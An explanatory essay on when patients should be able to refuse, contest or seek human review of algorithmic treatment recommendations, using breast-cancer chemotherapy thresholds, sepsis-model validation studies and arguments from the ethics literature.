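# When a patient should be able to object to an algorithm's treatment decision

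## What is an automated treatment decision, and what can a patient object to?

An automated treatment decision is a choice about a patient's medical care that software makes, or helps a clinician make, by analysing data about that patient. The software may classify a scan, estimate how likely a disease is to return, rank drugs or adjust a dose. Patients have long had the right to refuse a proposed treatment. It is much less settled whether they may also refuse the use of software, contest its output or insist that a person review the case.

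Suppose a woman has had a breast cancer tumour removed, and the next decision is whether she should also have chemotherapy to lower the chance that the cancer comes back. Chemotherapy has serious side effects, and some women who have it would have stayed well without it. At her next appointment, her oncologist tells her that the hospital's software recommends it. She is uneasy, but it is unclear exactly what troubles her and who would have to answer her.

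### Prediction, recommendation and decision

The statement "The software recommends chemotherapy" combines several steps. The recommendation rests on a prediction, which is the probability or classification that an algorithm gives for one patient, in this case the chance that her cancer will return. A prediction can be wrong because, for example, someone typed in the wrong tumour size or the developers trained the algorithm on women unlike her.

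A recommendation is a proposed action. To turn a prediction into a recommendation, someone has to decide how high the risk must be before chemotherapy is worth its side effects. The people who built the software or wrote the guideline behind it have usually set this cut-off, called the treatment threshold, before the patient arrives. The decision is the choice of whether to go ahead with chemotherapy.

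She can object to one of these without objecting to the others. She might accept the predicted risk but reject the recommendation, because she dreads lasting nerve damage more than the threshold allows for. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, remark that accuracy is a good measure of a diagnosis but a less fitting one for a treatment recommendation. A pathologist can establish whether a lump was malignant, but no laboratory can establish that chemotherapy was the right recommendation for this woman, since that depends partly on what she was willing to put up with.

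### Three levels of automation

In *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, an article on European data protection law and patients' rights, Van Kolfschooten (2024) sorts medical AI into three levels by how much of the decision the software makes.

Assisting systems, also called clinical decision support, make a suggestion that the clinician can accept or reject. Van Kolfschooten's example is a tool that classifies a photograph of a skin lesion as benign or malignant. The doctor looks at the photograph and the classification, then makes the diagnosis. Van Kolfschooten also puts the selection of breast cancer therapy in this group.

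Partly automated systems make decisions themselves and involve a person only in certain cases. For example, one kind of image triage sorts scans into positive and negative and shows a clinician the original only when the result is borderline. Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, held workshops with 31 developers, clinicians, patient representatives and legal and policy experts about a semi-automated system that reads cells from the oesophagus, collected with a small sponge on a string that the patient swallows. The pathologists were content for software to handle the straightforward samples as long as it sent them the atypical ones.

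In a fully automated system, nobody approves the individual decision. The standard example is automated insulin delivery. Older pumps calculate a dose after the patient enters what she ate and how much she exercised. An AI version would combine its sensor readings with data from a fitness tracker, the phone's location and even hand gestures to learn her habits and deliver insulin accordingly. Van Kolfschooten wrote in 2024 that full automation was not yet entirely possible. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, treats it as already emerging, citing Utah's pilot of automated prescription renewals among other examples.

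Other classifications sort software by the work it does. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*, which concerns the codes that American doctors use for billing, classifies software as "assistive" only if it detects relevant data and leaves the analysis and interpretation to the physician. By that standard, the breast cancer software does more than assist, because it gives the oncologist a conclusion. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* likewise separates software that marks up an X-ray from software that proposes a plan for the dentist to approve or reject.

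The level of automation a system is assigned on paper is a poor guide to how much thinking the clinician does. *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2020) lists several ways of dividing the labour, including one in which the system makes the diagnosis and the professional merely ratifies it. If an oncologist just reads the recommendation off the screen and books the first infusion, the hospital will file this as decision support, though the software has in effect chosen the treatment. Van Kolfschooten lists breast cancer therapy selection as assisting AI and the matching of cancer drugs to a patient's molecular profile as full automation, but the two might look identical on a screen. They differ in whether anyone weighs the result afterwards. This matters legally because European law gives people special rights against a solely automated decision, meaning one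 that lacks meaningful human involvement. Van Kolfschooten thinks that whether a clinician's part was meaningful will probably have to be settled case by case.

### Four ways to object

The woman with breast cancer could mean at least four things by "objection", and in each case she would be asking for something different.

The patient can refuse the treatment. She tells the oncologist that she will not have chemotherapy, and the oncologist complies by not giving it. She does not have to give a reason, and Redrup Hill and colleagues point out that distrust of AI is as good a ground for refusing treatment as any other.

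A patient can also object to the algorithm's involvement. She may be willing to have chemotherapy but want her oncologist to work out whether she needs it without using the software. This request is directed at the hospital as much as the oncologist, since the hospital has made the software part of its routine. The request may also come too late, because the software has already processed her data by the time she hears of the recommendation. The oncologist can promise to set the output aside, but may not be able to forget it.

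In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) separate two claims that this sort of refusal can combine. The first, "Do not use it on me", is a negative claim, and they give it substantial weight, particularly where privacy or a consequential automated decision is at stake. The second, "Give me another route to the same care", is a positive claim on staff, time and equipment, which they find harder to justify. Their subject is large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, but the distinction also applies to algorithms that make treatment decisions.

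When she contests the recommendation, she argues that it is wrong and asks for it to be changed. Ploug and Holm regard the bare right to say "I disagree" as empty. What a patient needs, in their view, is a right to demand an adequate explanation, and they name four things she should be able to challenge:

- the data: her record gives the wrong hormone-receptor status for the tumour;
- bias: the developers had few patients of her age or ethnic background to train on;
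- performance: the software makes more errors than anyone has told her, or nobody has tested it properly;
- the division of labour: the oncologist only signed off what the software produced.

(The illustrations from her case are not Ploug and Holm's.) She needs information to make any of these arguments, and Ploug and Holm list thirteen items, including the key inputs behind the result, the alternatives with their probabilities, and the conditions that would lead to reconsideration. They don't want every patient to receive the whole list. The only item they think clinicians must always disclose is that they used AI advice, because otherwise the patient would not know there was anything to contest. A later chapter, *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2021), presents all this as an application of a more general right to contest medical decisions. On that view, she could equally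 challenge a judgement her oncologist reached without AI.

Finally, she can ask for human review, in which a person with the authority to change the outcome examines her case afresh. She doesn't have to claim that anything is wrong. Even if she is already seeing an oncologist, she can ask for someone to form a view from the pathology report, the scans and her own circumstances, rather than from the software's summary of them. The hospital would have to find that person and give them the time. Yu adds that a clinician's presence is not enough, since a reviewer must be able to understand the recommendation, step in, and reverse its consequences.

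Van Kolfschooten distinguishes contesting a decision from requesting human review, because a patient can do either without the other. A patient who asks for human review is not necessarily asking for a different result, and the reviewer may well confirm a decision to give chemotherapy. A patient can also contest a result without asking for a human, since a hospital could in principle settle the dispute automatically, for instance by correcting the record and running the software again.

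A second opinion is different again. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, define it as an assessment free of the treating physician and team's influence, and argue that another, independent AI system could provide it. If they are right, the woman could get her second opinion without getting a human review.

Participants in the focus groups reported in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2021) wanted to be able to opt out of AI involvement. They also wanted to be able to dispute an algorithm's recommendations and correct any they believed were wrong. These are separate wishes, even if the same person holds both, because someone who has opted out has no recommendation to correct.

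### Why informed consent does not settle the matter

The right to refuse treatment rests on informed consent, which is the patient's voluntary agreement to a treatment after learning its material risks and the alternatives. The patient must also be capable of making the decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to someone else doing something to them under a certain description. The woman, for example, consents to her oncologist giving her chemotherapy, described as a course of particular drugs with particular likely effects. Article 5 of the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on human rights and medicine, protects the right to refuse treatment. The Council of Europe's *Potential impact of AI on the doctor-patient relationship* stresses that the patient must get the information in a form she can easily understand.

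That structure fits an infusion well, but it fits the software badly, because the software processes her data and informs her oncologist's reasoning without doing anything to her body. Doctors have never asked permission for everything that informs their reasoning. The Council of Europe observes that they routinely consult models, charts and X-rays without discussing them as part of consent. It adds that a system which interprets a scan in effect provides clinical expertise, and that this may be different in kind from a chart. It describes whether doctors must disclose every use of AI as "a more difficult question".

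Temsah and colleagues reach a similar conclusion: patients have strong claims over their bodies and health information, but less clearly established claims over the tools their doctors use to reason. They prefer to compare the software to a trainee who takes part in an operation, since patients have a recognised interest in knowing who contributes to their care. The comparison is helpful but limited, because a surgeon can send a trainee out of the room, while software may run through the hospital's record-keeping, searches and risk scores all at once. They concede that it is then hard to say where participation stops and background infrastructure begins.

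*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review from October 2026, separates "consent for medical AI" into three issues: whether the patient has validly consented to the procedure, whether the AI's role is material to that decision, and whether the hospital is processing the patient's data lawfully. The woman could therefore sign a valid consent form for chemotherapy without anyone having addressed whether the hospital was processing her data lawfully.

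A right to refuse only protects a patient from interference, and much of what she might want requires other people to do something. Van Kolfschooten argues that the right to physical integrity lets a patient refuse an automated procedure but does not entitle her to human intervention or an alternative without AI. Where no such alternative exists, a patient who refuses goes without the care. Redrup Hill and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for England. They find it unclear whether a patient may refuse to let an AI system read her tissue slides, but lean towards thinking that she may. However, the common law gives her no right to dictate how the laboratory processes her samples, so she could not insist that a pathologist read them instead.

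Refusal is also a poor way to correct a mistake. Ploug and Holm argue that withholding consent to AI diagnosis lets patients avoid the harm of an error but not correct it, and deprives them of any benefit the system offered. The same is true of refusing treatment. If the software used the wrong tumour size and the woman simply declines chemotherapy, the wrong figure stays in her record. If the recommendation was sound, she has given up a treatment that might have helped her.

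### The patient's objection and the clinician's override

An override is a clinician's choice to act against the algorithm's recommendation, and it can happen without any objection from the patient. The oncologist might decide before the appointment that chemotherapy would be too hard on this woman's heart, and never mention that the software recommended it. A patient can also object when the clinician agrees with the algorithm. If the woman refuses chemotherapy, the oncologist might respect her refusal while still thinking the recommendation correct. She could also object to an override, if she learned that the software had recommended chemotherapy and wanted to know why her doctor had dismissed it.

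In practice the two often mix. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A hypothetical system recommends full-dose blood thinners, but the doctor prefers to withhold treatment and monitor closely. The patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and is worried about them. Those worries give the doctor information the system may lack and a reason to depart from its recommendation, but the patient has not yet refused anything.

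Much of the literature on conflicts between clinicians and algorithms is about whether the clinician should defer to the system, overrule it, or call in a colleague. Pozzi and colleagues doubt that any of these works as a general rule, partly because the doctor and the system may both be wrong, or each partly right. A rule that calls in a colleague whenever the two disagree doesn't help a patient whose oncologist agrees with the software, because nobody will review the decision unless she asks.

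## How does a predicted risk become a recommendation to treat?

Setting a treatment threshold means weighing what chemotherapy might prevent against what it will put the patient through. This can be written as a formula with four terms, two of which depend on what the patient cares about.

### The treatment threshold

Let p be the predicted chance that the woman's cancer returns without chemotherapy. Let r be the relative risk reduction, the share of those recurrences that chemotherapy prevents. Let B be how much avoiding a recurrence is worth to her, and let H be how bad the treatment would be for her, on the same scale.

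Chemotherapy helps her only if the cancer was going to return and the drugs would have stopped it, so her expected benefit is p × r × B. She bears the harm whether or not the cancer was ever going to return. Treating is therefore better than not treating when

p × r × B > H

Dividing both sides by r × B gives the risk above which this holds:

p > H ÷ (r × B)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. It goes up if the side effects are worse, and down if the drugs work better or she dreads a recurrence more.

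The threshold approach comes from two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. In their basic model, a doctor is unsure whether a patient has a disease, and treatment helps people who have it and harms people who don't. The doctor should treat once the disease is likely enough for the expected benefit to outweigh the expected harm. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of ordering a test first, which gives two cut-offs. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower cut-off, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between.

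The breast cancer case differs slightly because p is the chance of a future event that the treatment is meant to prevent. *The threshold model revisited* argues that the classic model fails when such outcomes are part of the definition of the disease, because it then counts them twice, once in the probabilities and once in the values. It also criticizes the original model for not explicitly taking the decision-maker's values into account. The formula above counts recurrence once, through p, and has separate terms for the patient's values.

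In the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, Sinclair, Cook and colleagues, including Pauker, expressed the same result in terms doctors use more often. The number needed to treat is how many people must have a treatment for one of them to benefit. The threshold number is the largest number needed to treat at which the treatment is still worthwhile, which is B ÷ H in the notation used here. Their minimum risk for treatment is 1 divided by the product of the threshold number and the relative risk reduction.

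### One prediction, two choices

Suppose two women, Ruth and Marta, have the same kind of tumour, and the software gives each of them a 20% chance of recurrence without chemotherapy. Suppose chemotherapy prevents 30% of recurrences. (All these figures are invented.) Out of 100 women like them, 20 would have a recurrence without chemotherapy. If all 100 had chemotherapy, 6 of those 20 would avoid a recurrence and 14 would have one anyway. The other 80 would not have had a recurrence even without treatment, so 94 of the 100 would go through chemotherapy without avoiding a recurrence.

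Ruth fears a recurrence far more than the treatment. She puts H at 3% of B, which means she would have chemotherapy if it reduced her risk of recurrence by more than 3 percentage points. It would reduce her risk by 6 points. Her threshold for treatment is 0.03 ÷ 0.30, or a 10% risk. Her risk is 20%, so she should accept.

Marta repairs watches for a living and dreads lasting nerve damage in her fingers. She puts H at 10% of B, so chemotherapy would have to lower her risk of recurrence by more than 10 percentage points to be worthwhile to her. Her threshold is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or about 33%, and her predicted risk is below that, so she should decline. In Sinclair and colleagues' terms, about 17 women must be treated to prevent one recurrence. Ruth would accept chemotherapy if that number were as high as 33, but Marta would accept it only up to 10.

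The prediction is correct for both women, but Ruth should accept treatment and Marta should decline it. A more accurate algorithm might not change either choice. Both choices would still be right if a better model put the risk at 12% or 30%.

Suppose the software recommends chemotherapy to everyone whose risk is above 15%. With r at 30%, that rule is right only for someone who puts H at 4.5% of B. The developers have made that judgement for every patient, perhaps without thinking of it in those terms. The software recommends chemotherapy to both women, and this suits Ruth only because her threshold happens to be lower than the developers'.

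H combines how likely each side effect is with how much the patient would mind it, so it is only partly a matter of taste. If Marta thinks nerve damage is nearly certain when it is actually uncommon, her oncologist should correct her, and her threshold may come down. But she isn't making a mistake if she knows the odds and still minds nerve damage more than most people would.

Real patients don't arrive with a known value for H, but *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes several methods of obtaining one. In the standard gamble, a person chooses between the certainty of living for some years in impaired health and a gamble that could result in full health or death. The interviewer varies the odds until the person has no preference, and those odds give a value for the impaired state. In the time trade-off, the person says how much time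 in good health they would consider equal to a longer period in worse health.

These interviews take a long time, so researchers commonly survey a sample of the population and use the resulting scores. An individual's score may differ from the group's, and her answers can shift with the wording of the question. Ruth's 3% and Marta's 10% are therefore much more precise than any figure a clinic would get. An oncologist could still ask roughly how large a reduction in risk would make chemotherapy worth having, and a rough answer is often enough. If Marta's "at least 10 points" really meant 8 or 12, the 6 points the treatment offers her would still be too few.

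### A tool that gives probabilities

PREDICT Breast is a free online tool for this kind of decision. The user enters the woman's age and details of the tumour, and the tool estimates her chance of survival with and without each treatment. *PREDICT*, a case study from Britain's Research Excellence Framework, describes the tool's key output as the absolute reduction in deaths expected from chemotherapy at five and ten years. This corresponds to p × r, with death from breast cancer in place of recurrence.

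The tool doesn't advise anyone to have chemotherapy. Its NHS web page says that it helps show how treatments after surgery might improve survival and that side effects matter too, and recommends that patients use it with their doctor. A newer version, launched in 2024, includes some harms from treatment, but these are deaths from other causes. The formula's H should also include the sickness, tiredness and nerve damage that a woman lives through.

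The threshold has to come from somewhere else, and a hospital may supply one. The Cambridge Breast Unit usually advises against chemotherapy if the predicted ten-year benefit is below 3 percentage points and in favour of it above 5. In between, the advice depends more on other factors, including the patient's preferences. These cut-offs are judgements about H and B made for a whole clinic, but they are at least explicit, and the middle band leaves some room for Ruth and Marta to choose differently. A patient whose predicted benefit is 6 points falls outside that band, so if she feels as Marta does, she will have to say so.

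### Should the patient's values set the threshold?

Some systems go further than PREDICT and rank the treatments. McDougall's *Computer knows best?* (2019) uses the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted cancer treatments into green, amber and red groups and ranked them by how long patients survived free of disease. McDougall objected partly because the ranking put length of life first for every patient, though not everyone does. She also thought the system hid that its ranking rested on a value judgement, so doctors and patients might mistake the top option for the medically correct answer.

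McDougall wants "value-flexible" systems, which would let each patient's goals shape the ranking from the start. She doesn't think it is enough for the doctor and patient to discuss the list afterwards, because the patient would then be reacting to a ranking based on someone else's values. She also thinks value-flexible systems could prompt conversations about goals that often don't happen now.

*Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, a response to McDougall, argues that she fails to distinguish evidence-based advice from decision-making and overlooks the potential of machine learning to personalise medicine. The distinction matters because Watson only advised. But a list coloured green, amber and red combines evidence with a judgement about which outcomes matter most.

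*Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* (Birch, Creel and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar argument to breast screening. Many algorithms that read mammograms produce a probability of cancer, but the developers can hide it and show only "recall" or "don't recall", based on a cut-off they have chosen. A low cut-off leads to more unnecessary biopsies, and a high one misses more cancers. Birch and colleagues argue that no single cut-off can be right for everyone, because women differ in which mistake they would rather risk.

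One proposal is a questionnaire modelled on those that financial advisers use to find out how much risk an investor will tolerate. It would ask, for example, whether a woman would rather risk complications from treating a harmless lump or risk missing a cancer. The algorithm could then show the raw probability and leave the clinician to apply her answers, or it could use her answers to produce a recommendation for the clinician to accept or overturn.

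The article also reports a survey of patients. The deposited dataset, *Survey of patient advocacy groups regarding the use of AI* (2021), covers members of groups affiliated with three American universities. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), a news item from the institute where Creel was a fellow, refers instead to focus groups. Most respondents to the survey were comfortable with AI only if a human also read the image. Most were also worried that a doctor or an algorithm might hide uncertainty from them or resolve it without considering their preferences. People who join advocacy groups have probably thought about these questions more than most patients have, so the survey is better evidence that the worry exists than of how common it is.

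Birch and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties with personalised thresholds. The wording of a questionnaire can influence people's answers, and many women have never heard of overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have harmed them. Someone who is normally relaxed about risk may want to be cautious this time, so the system has to let her say so. Some patients won't have a preference, or won't want to give one, so someone must still choose a sensible default threshold for them.

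### Wrong data and models that do not fit

The formula also helps distinguish the ways a recommendation might be wrong. The hospital may have given the software the wrong data about the patient. The data may be right but the model a poor fit for someone like her. The model may predict something other than the outcome that matters. Or the prediction may be fine, but the threshold for treatment may differ from the one she would choose. Whether she can object to the use of an algorithm at all is a separate question.

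Wrong data is the simplest ground for an objection. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Ruth's record says her tumour measured 32 millimetres when it measured 23, and correcting it lowers her predicted risk from 20% to 12%. The hospital should fix the record, but the recommendation would still be to treat, because 12% is above Ruth's threshold of 10%. For a woman with a threshold of 15%, the same correction would change the recommendation to no treatment.

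A model that doesn't fit is harder for a patient to spot, because nothing in her record is wrong. The best-known example is a model that Epic Systems, which makes electronic records software for hospitals, released in 2018 to warn staff when a patient was at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

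The usual measure for such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition higher than one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63. Epic's own fact sheet had given 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic disputed the study.

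That was the first version, and in 2022 Epic released a second, which a hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. It performed better than the first version at every site, but most of its alerts were still false. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases also varied widely between sites. It was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, in Georgia. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

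The new version's measured accuracy also depends on whether it is judged once per patient or on every score. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it without local adjustment at three hospitals around Boston. The model's AUC was 0.86 when judged on each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when judged on every score as it appeared, which is closer to what a nurse or doctor sees. By the second method, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. An Epic spokesperson quoted by Vaidya said the company already advised local validation and customisation. If so, a patient can reasonably ask whether her own hospital has done either.

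Models also go out of date. Earlier versions of PREDICT were based on data from women diagnosed between 1999 and 2003, and survival has improved since. The developers compared the old and new versions on women from the West Midlands of England. The old version would have made about 10,000 of them candidates for chemotherapy, and the new version moved 38% of those into the low-risk group. A woman assessed with the old version could therefore have had chemotherapy that the newer figures would not support, even if her data were accurate, the tool worked properly and her oncologist was careful.

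### The wrong prediction target

An algorithm can predict its target well and still mislead if the target is a poor stand-in for what the decision is about. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (*Science*, 2019), a study of software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

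But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Because the algorithm used predicted costs as a measure of need, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score, even though it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers later worked with the developer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which removed most of the bias in their tests.

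Nobody could have found this fault by checking one patient's record. A Black patient who was turned down would have seen an accurate record and, if she had asked, a fairly accurate forecast of her costs. Her objection would have been that cost was the wrong thing to forecast, and researchers needed data on thousands of patients to establish that.

*Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a University of Michigan article, reports one of the Michigan researchers as saying that Epic's analysis of its sepsis model wasn't wrong, but that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he called imprecise and not clinically meaningful. So part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from disagreement about what the model should predict.

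The breast cancer tool PREDICT estimates deaths but not recurrences, which its data did not include. A woman may most want to avoid going through cancer again, even a cancer she would survive, and PREDICT's estimate, though sound, does not cover that risk.

### Someone else's threshold

Unlike all of these objections, Marta's is to the threshold behind the recommendation, which gives too little weight to something she minds very much. Her data are right, the model fits, and it predicts what she cares about.

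Weinstein and Gurel, both physicians, described a similar case in the *Los Angeles Times* in July 2026. An AI symptom checker had flagged a retired teacher's abnormal heart rhythm and favoured an invasive procedure. The teacher arrived frightened and convinced that there was only one correct path. It turned out that what mattered most to this patient was avoiding a long recovery and staying well enough to visit grandchildren, and medication with monitoring suited those aims better. The authors don't think the software was wrong about the medicine. (Weinstein also works for Microsoft, which develops AI systems.)

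Whoever sets a threshold can also have interests of their own. Yu and colleagues discuss a 14-year-old boy, short but with no known medical cause, whose doctor is considering growth hormone. The boy might think two extra centimetres worth two years of daily injections, while his doctor, the drug's manufacturer and the insurer might each see it differently. To show how easily a language model can be steered towards one party's values, they gave GPT-4 the case three times, instructing it to answer once each as the doctor, the insurance company and the parents. Kohane, a co-author, argues in Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) that training with human feedback deserves more scrutiny for this reason, because it shapes whose perspective a system puts first.

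A language model may have no cut-off for the patient to ask about, since the values are spread through its training and instructions. *Clinical AI needs visible value labels* describes one proposal for this, in which evaluators would test a system on cases where the choice depends on values and publish a label showing how its choices compared with those of groups such as patients and insurers. Marta could learn from such a label that the software leans towards treatment more than most patients do, but the label would not show her oncologist how much she minds losing the feeling in her fingers.

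## Should a patient be able to refuse the algorithm as well as the treatment?

Marta can refuse chemotherapy whatever her oncologist thinks of her reasons. Ethicists and lawyers disagree about whether she should also be able to keep the software out of the decision. Ploug and Holm want patients to be able to contest what an AI system recommends. In 2020 they argued that patients should also have a right to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning altogether, for three reasons: doctors help patients form their values and act on them, AI systems can be biased and opaque, and a patient may have rational concerns about what AI in health care will do to society.

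Their argument covers older rule-based programs as well as machine learning, but not AI that carries out treatment, such as surgical robots. Each of the three reasons might justify something less than a right to refuse. Perhaps the hospital only has to tell patients about the software, or improve it.

### The doctor's part in a patient's values

Marta knew that chemotherapy would have to lower her risk by at least 10 percentage points to be worth having. Few patients have a figure like that in mind, and many work out what matters to them while talking to someone. A woman might say she would do anything to avoid a recurrence, then hesitate when her oncologist describes what numb fingers would mean for her work. Ploug and Holm think doctors have a role both in forming such preferences and in acting on them.

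This is a good reason to keep the conversation but a weaker reason to remove the software. The oncologist could have the same conversation while using PREDICT, and the survival figures might improve the discussion. Refusing the software also wouldn't guarantee a conversation, since a hurried oncologist can apply the clinic's cut-off without asking Marta anything.

Better software might also solve part of the problem. A threshold based on a questionnaire, as Birch and colleagues proposed, could help Marta act on her values once she knows what they are. It is less clear that answering the questions would help her discover them.

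The argument supports refusal where software has replaced the conversation with the patient, either because the system is fully automated or because the oncologist just reads out the recommendation and books the infusion. Even then, the patient mainly needs a clinician who will talk to her, and she may not mind if that clinician uses an algorithm.

### Bias and opacity

Suppose the developers had few patients of Ruth's ethnic background to train on, and nobody can trace how the software arrived at her 20% risk. Her oncologist then can't tell whether the figure is as reliable for Ruth as it is for other women.

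Bias alone is mainly a reason to repair the software. Obermeyer's team removed most of the bias from the cost algorithm by changing what it predicted, which could help every patient it scored afterwards. If a patient had only withheld her own data, the algorithm would have stayed biased for everyone else.

Opacity makes this harder, because Ruth can't check the repair for herself. But the hospital could tell her how often the software is wrong for women of her background, even if nobody can explain her own prediction. She has less reason to refuse if the error rate is low, and good reason if nobody has measured it. Temsah and colleagues similarly argue that, with large language models, refusing may be a rational response to missing evidence when a patient belongs to a group that the data underrepresent.

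A patient who refuses the algorithm would be relying on a person instead, and people can be biased and opaque too. In *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence* (Amann, Vayena and colleagues, 2023), a study of stroke care, one health professional hoped that algorithms would bring fewer assumptions about a patient's age into decisions. A participant in the American focus groups behind *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* made a similar point about overweight patients, who complain that doctors blame their weight and don't look for other causes. The participant thought that software without that assumption would be an improvement, but that software that had learned it from doctors would continue the problem.

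The argument from bias therefore supports Ruth's refusal only if her oncologist's unaided judgement is likely to be fairer to her than the algorithm's, or at least easier for her to question. Otherwise, she would do better to demand the test results.

### Concerns about society

A patient who worries about the effects of AI on society might fear that oncologists will forget how to assess a tumour by themselves, or that a few companies will end up controlling everyone's medical data. More accurate software would not reassure her, and it might worry her more, because hospitals will adopt it faster. Telling her that her hospital uses the software doesn't answer her concern either, but it lets her act on it.

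Of Ploug and Holm's three reasons, this one leads most directly to refusal, but it has the least to do with the patient's own treatment. One patient's refusal will hardly affect whether hospitals adopt AI, so her objection is better understood as a matter of conscience. She doesn't want to take part in something she believes is harmful. She could also campaign or vote against the use of AI in hospitals, and many people would say that such an objection belongs in politics. The word "rational" raises a further difficulty, because somebody has to decide which concerns qualify.

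### A right based on autonomy

Iñigo de Miguel Beriain agrees that patients should have a right to refuse AI diagnosis and treatment planning, but he rejects the defence based on rational interests. He argues that this defence would work only if we were willing to judge each patient's ideology or religion. A Jehovah's Witness can refuse a blood transfusion without convincing the surgeon that their belief is reasonable, and it would be strange to expect more from a patient who distrusts AI.

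De Miguel Beriain bases the right on individual autonomy and social pluralism instead. The patient then doesn't need a good reason, but the right also becomes very broad, and he thinks it should give way in at least three circumstances:

- respecting the refusal would conflict with the doctor's obligation not to cause unnecessary harm or not to provide futile treatment;
- the costs of implementing the right would be too high;
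- recognising it would deprive other patients of their own right to adequate health care.

The limit on harm is consistent with letting patients refuse even life-saving treatment. A woman who declines chemotherapy is only asking her oncologist not to give it. If she declines the software and still wants chemotherapy, she is asking the oncologist to prescribe toxic drugs with less information than the hospital could have obtained. If the software were the only reliable way to tell whether those drugs would work for her, the oncologist might cause her nerve damage with drugs that don't help her.

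The other limits depend largely on how many people refuse. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory handles 1,000 samples a month, and a pathologist needs ten extra minutes to read each one without software. If 20 patients refuse, the extra work takes a little over three hours, which the laboratory can probably absorb. If 300 refuse, it takes 50 hours, and other patients will wait longer for their results. A hospital might therefore be able to honour the right only while few people use it.

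Whether the cost of a refusal is "too high" is also a matter of judgement, and the hospital may not be the best judge. A hospital that has already cut its pathology staff because of the software will find every refusal expensive. If that expense were enough to override a patient's right to refuse the algorithm, hospitals could remove the right by reorganising their staff.

### The doctor's choice of tools

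Opponents of a right to refuse AI can say that patients have never chosen their doctors' tools. Redrup Hill and colleagues point out that medical professionals decide which tests to carry out and which treatments to make available, partly because they oversee how the National Health Service spends its money. One stroke survivor whom Amann and colleagues interviewed also thought that doctors must be free to choose their tools. On this view, Marta cannot reject the software, just as she cannot reject the laboratory's microscope.

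The comparison works well for software that measures a tumour or estimates a risk, but less well for software that recommends chemotherapy. Unlike a microscope image, that recommendation includes a judgement about how bad the side effects are, and Marta has a strong claim to make that judgement herself.

A patient can protect her right to weigh the side effects without stopping her oncologist from using the software. She could ask the oncologist to show her the probability and ignore the recommendation. That wouldn't satisfy a patient who objects to how the software handles her data, or to AI in medicine generally.

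### Worse care and the cost to others

A patient who refuses the algorithm may also receive worse care. Temsah and colleagues warn that a clinician working without a language model may review the evidence more slowly or less completely, while colleagues who use one provide a different standard of care. If patients who opt out did worse, they could become a second tier of patients. Doctors' liability could also become unclear. But Temsah and colleagues treat this harm as a possibility, and they list the effect of opting out on patients' outcomes as a question for future research.

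Competent adults can already accept a worse chance of recovery for something they value more, provided they understand what they are giving up. The harm from refusing the software is therefore not necessarily a reason to deny the request. If refusing it would make Ruth's estimate less accurate, her oncologist should tell her by how much, as far as anyone knows, and then let her choose.

That answer is less convincing in an emergency, or when the patient can't understand the choice. Yu argues that protection should depend on factors including how much authority the AI has, how serious and reversible the harm would be, how urgent the case is and whether the patient can decide. A woman considering chemotherapy after surgery can usually give her oncologist a few days to work through the case by hand, but someone having a stroke needs treatment too quickly for that.

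Temsah and colleagues suggest that clinicians could lose skills as language models become routine, which would make care without them riskier. This would strengthen the medical case against refusing, but the loss of skill is also one of the social effects that might lead a patient to refuse. A hospital that wants to keep letting patients refuse has to give its staff practice in working without the software.

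Human-only care also takes time and money from other patients. Temsah and colleagues don't think a hospital must necessarily run a complete parallel service without AI. They think clinicians should discuss a reasonable alternative where one is available, and that refusal should not lead to coercion or the loss of otherwise appropriate care. Yu would reply that a right of refusal offers little protection if the patient has no alternative to choose. Both positions depend on whether a reasonable alternative exists, and they differ mainly over how hard a hospital should work to provide one.

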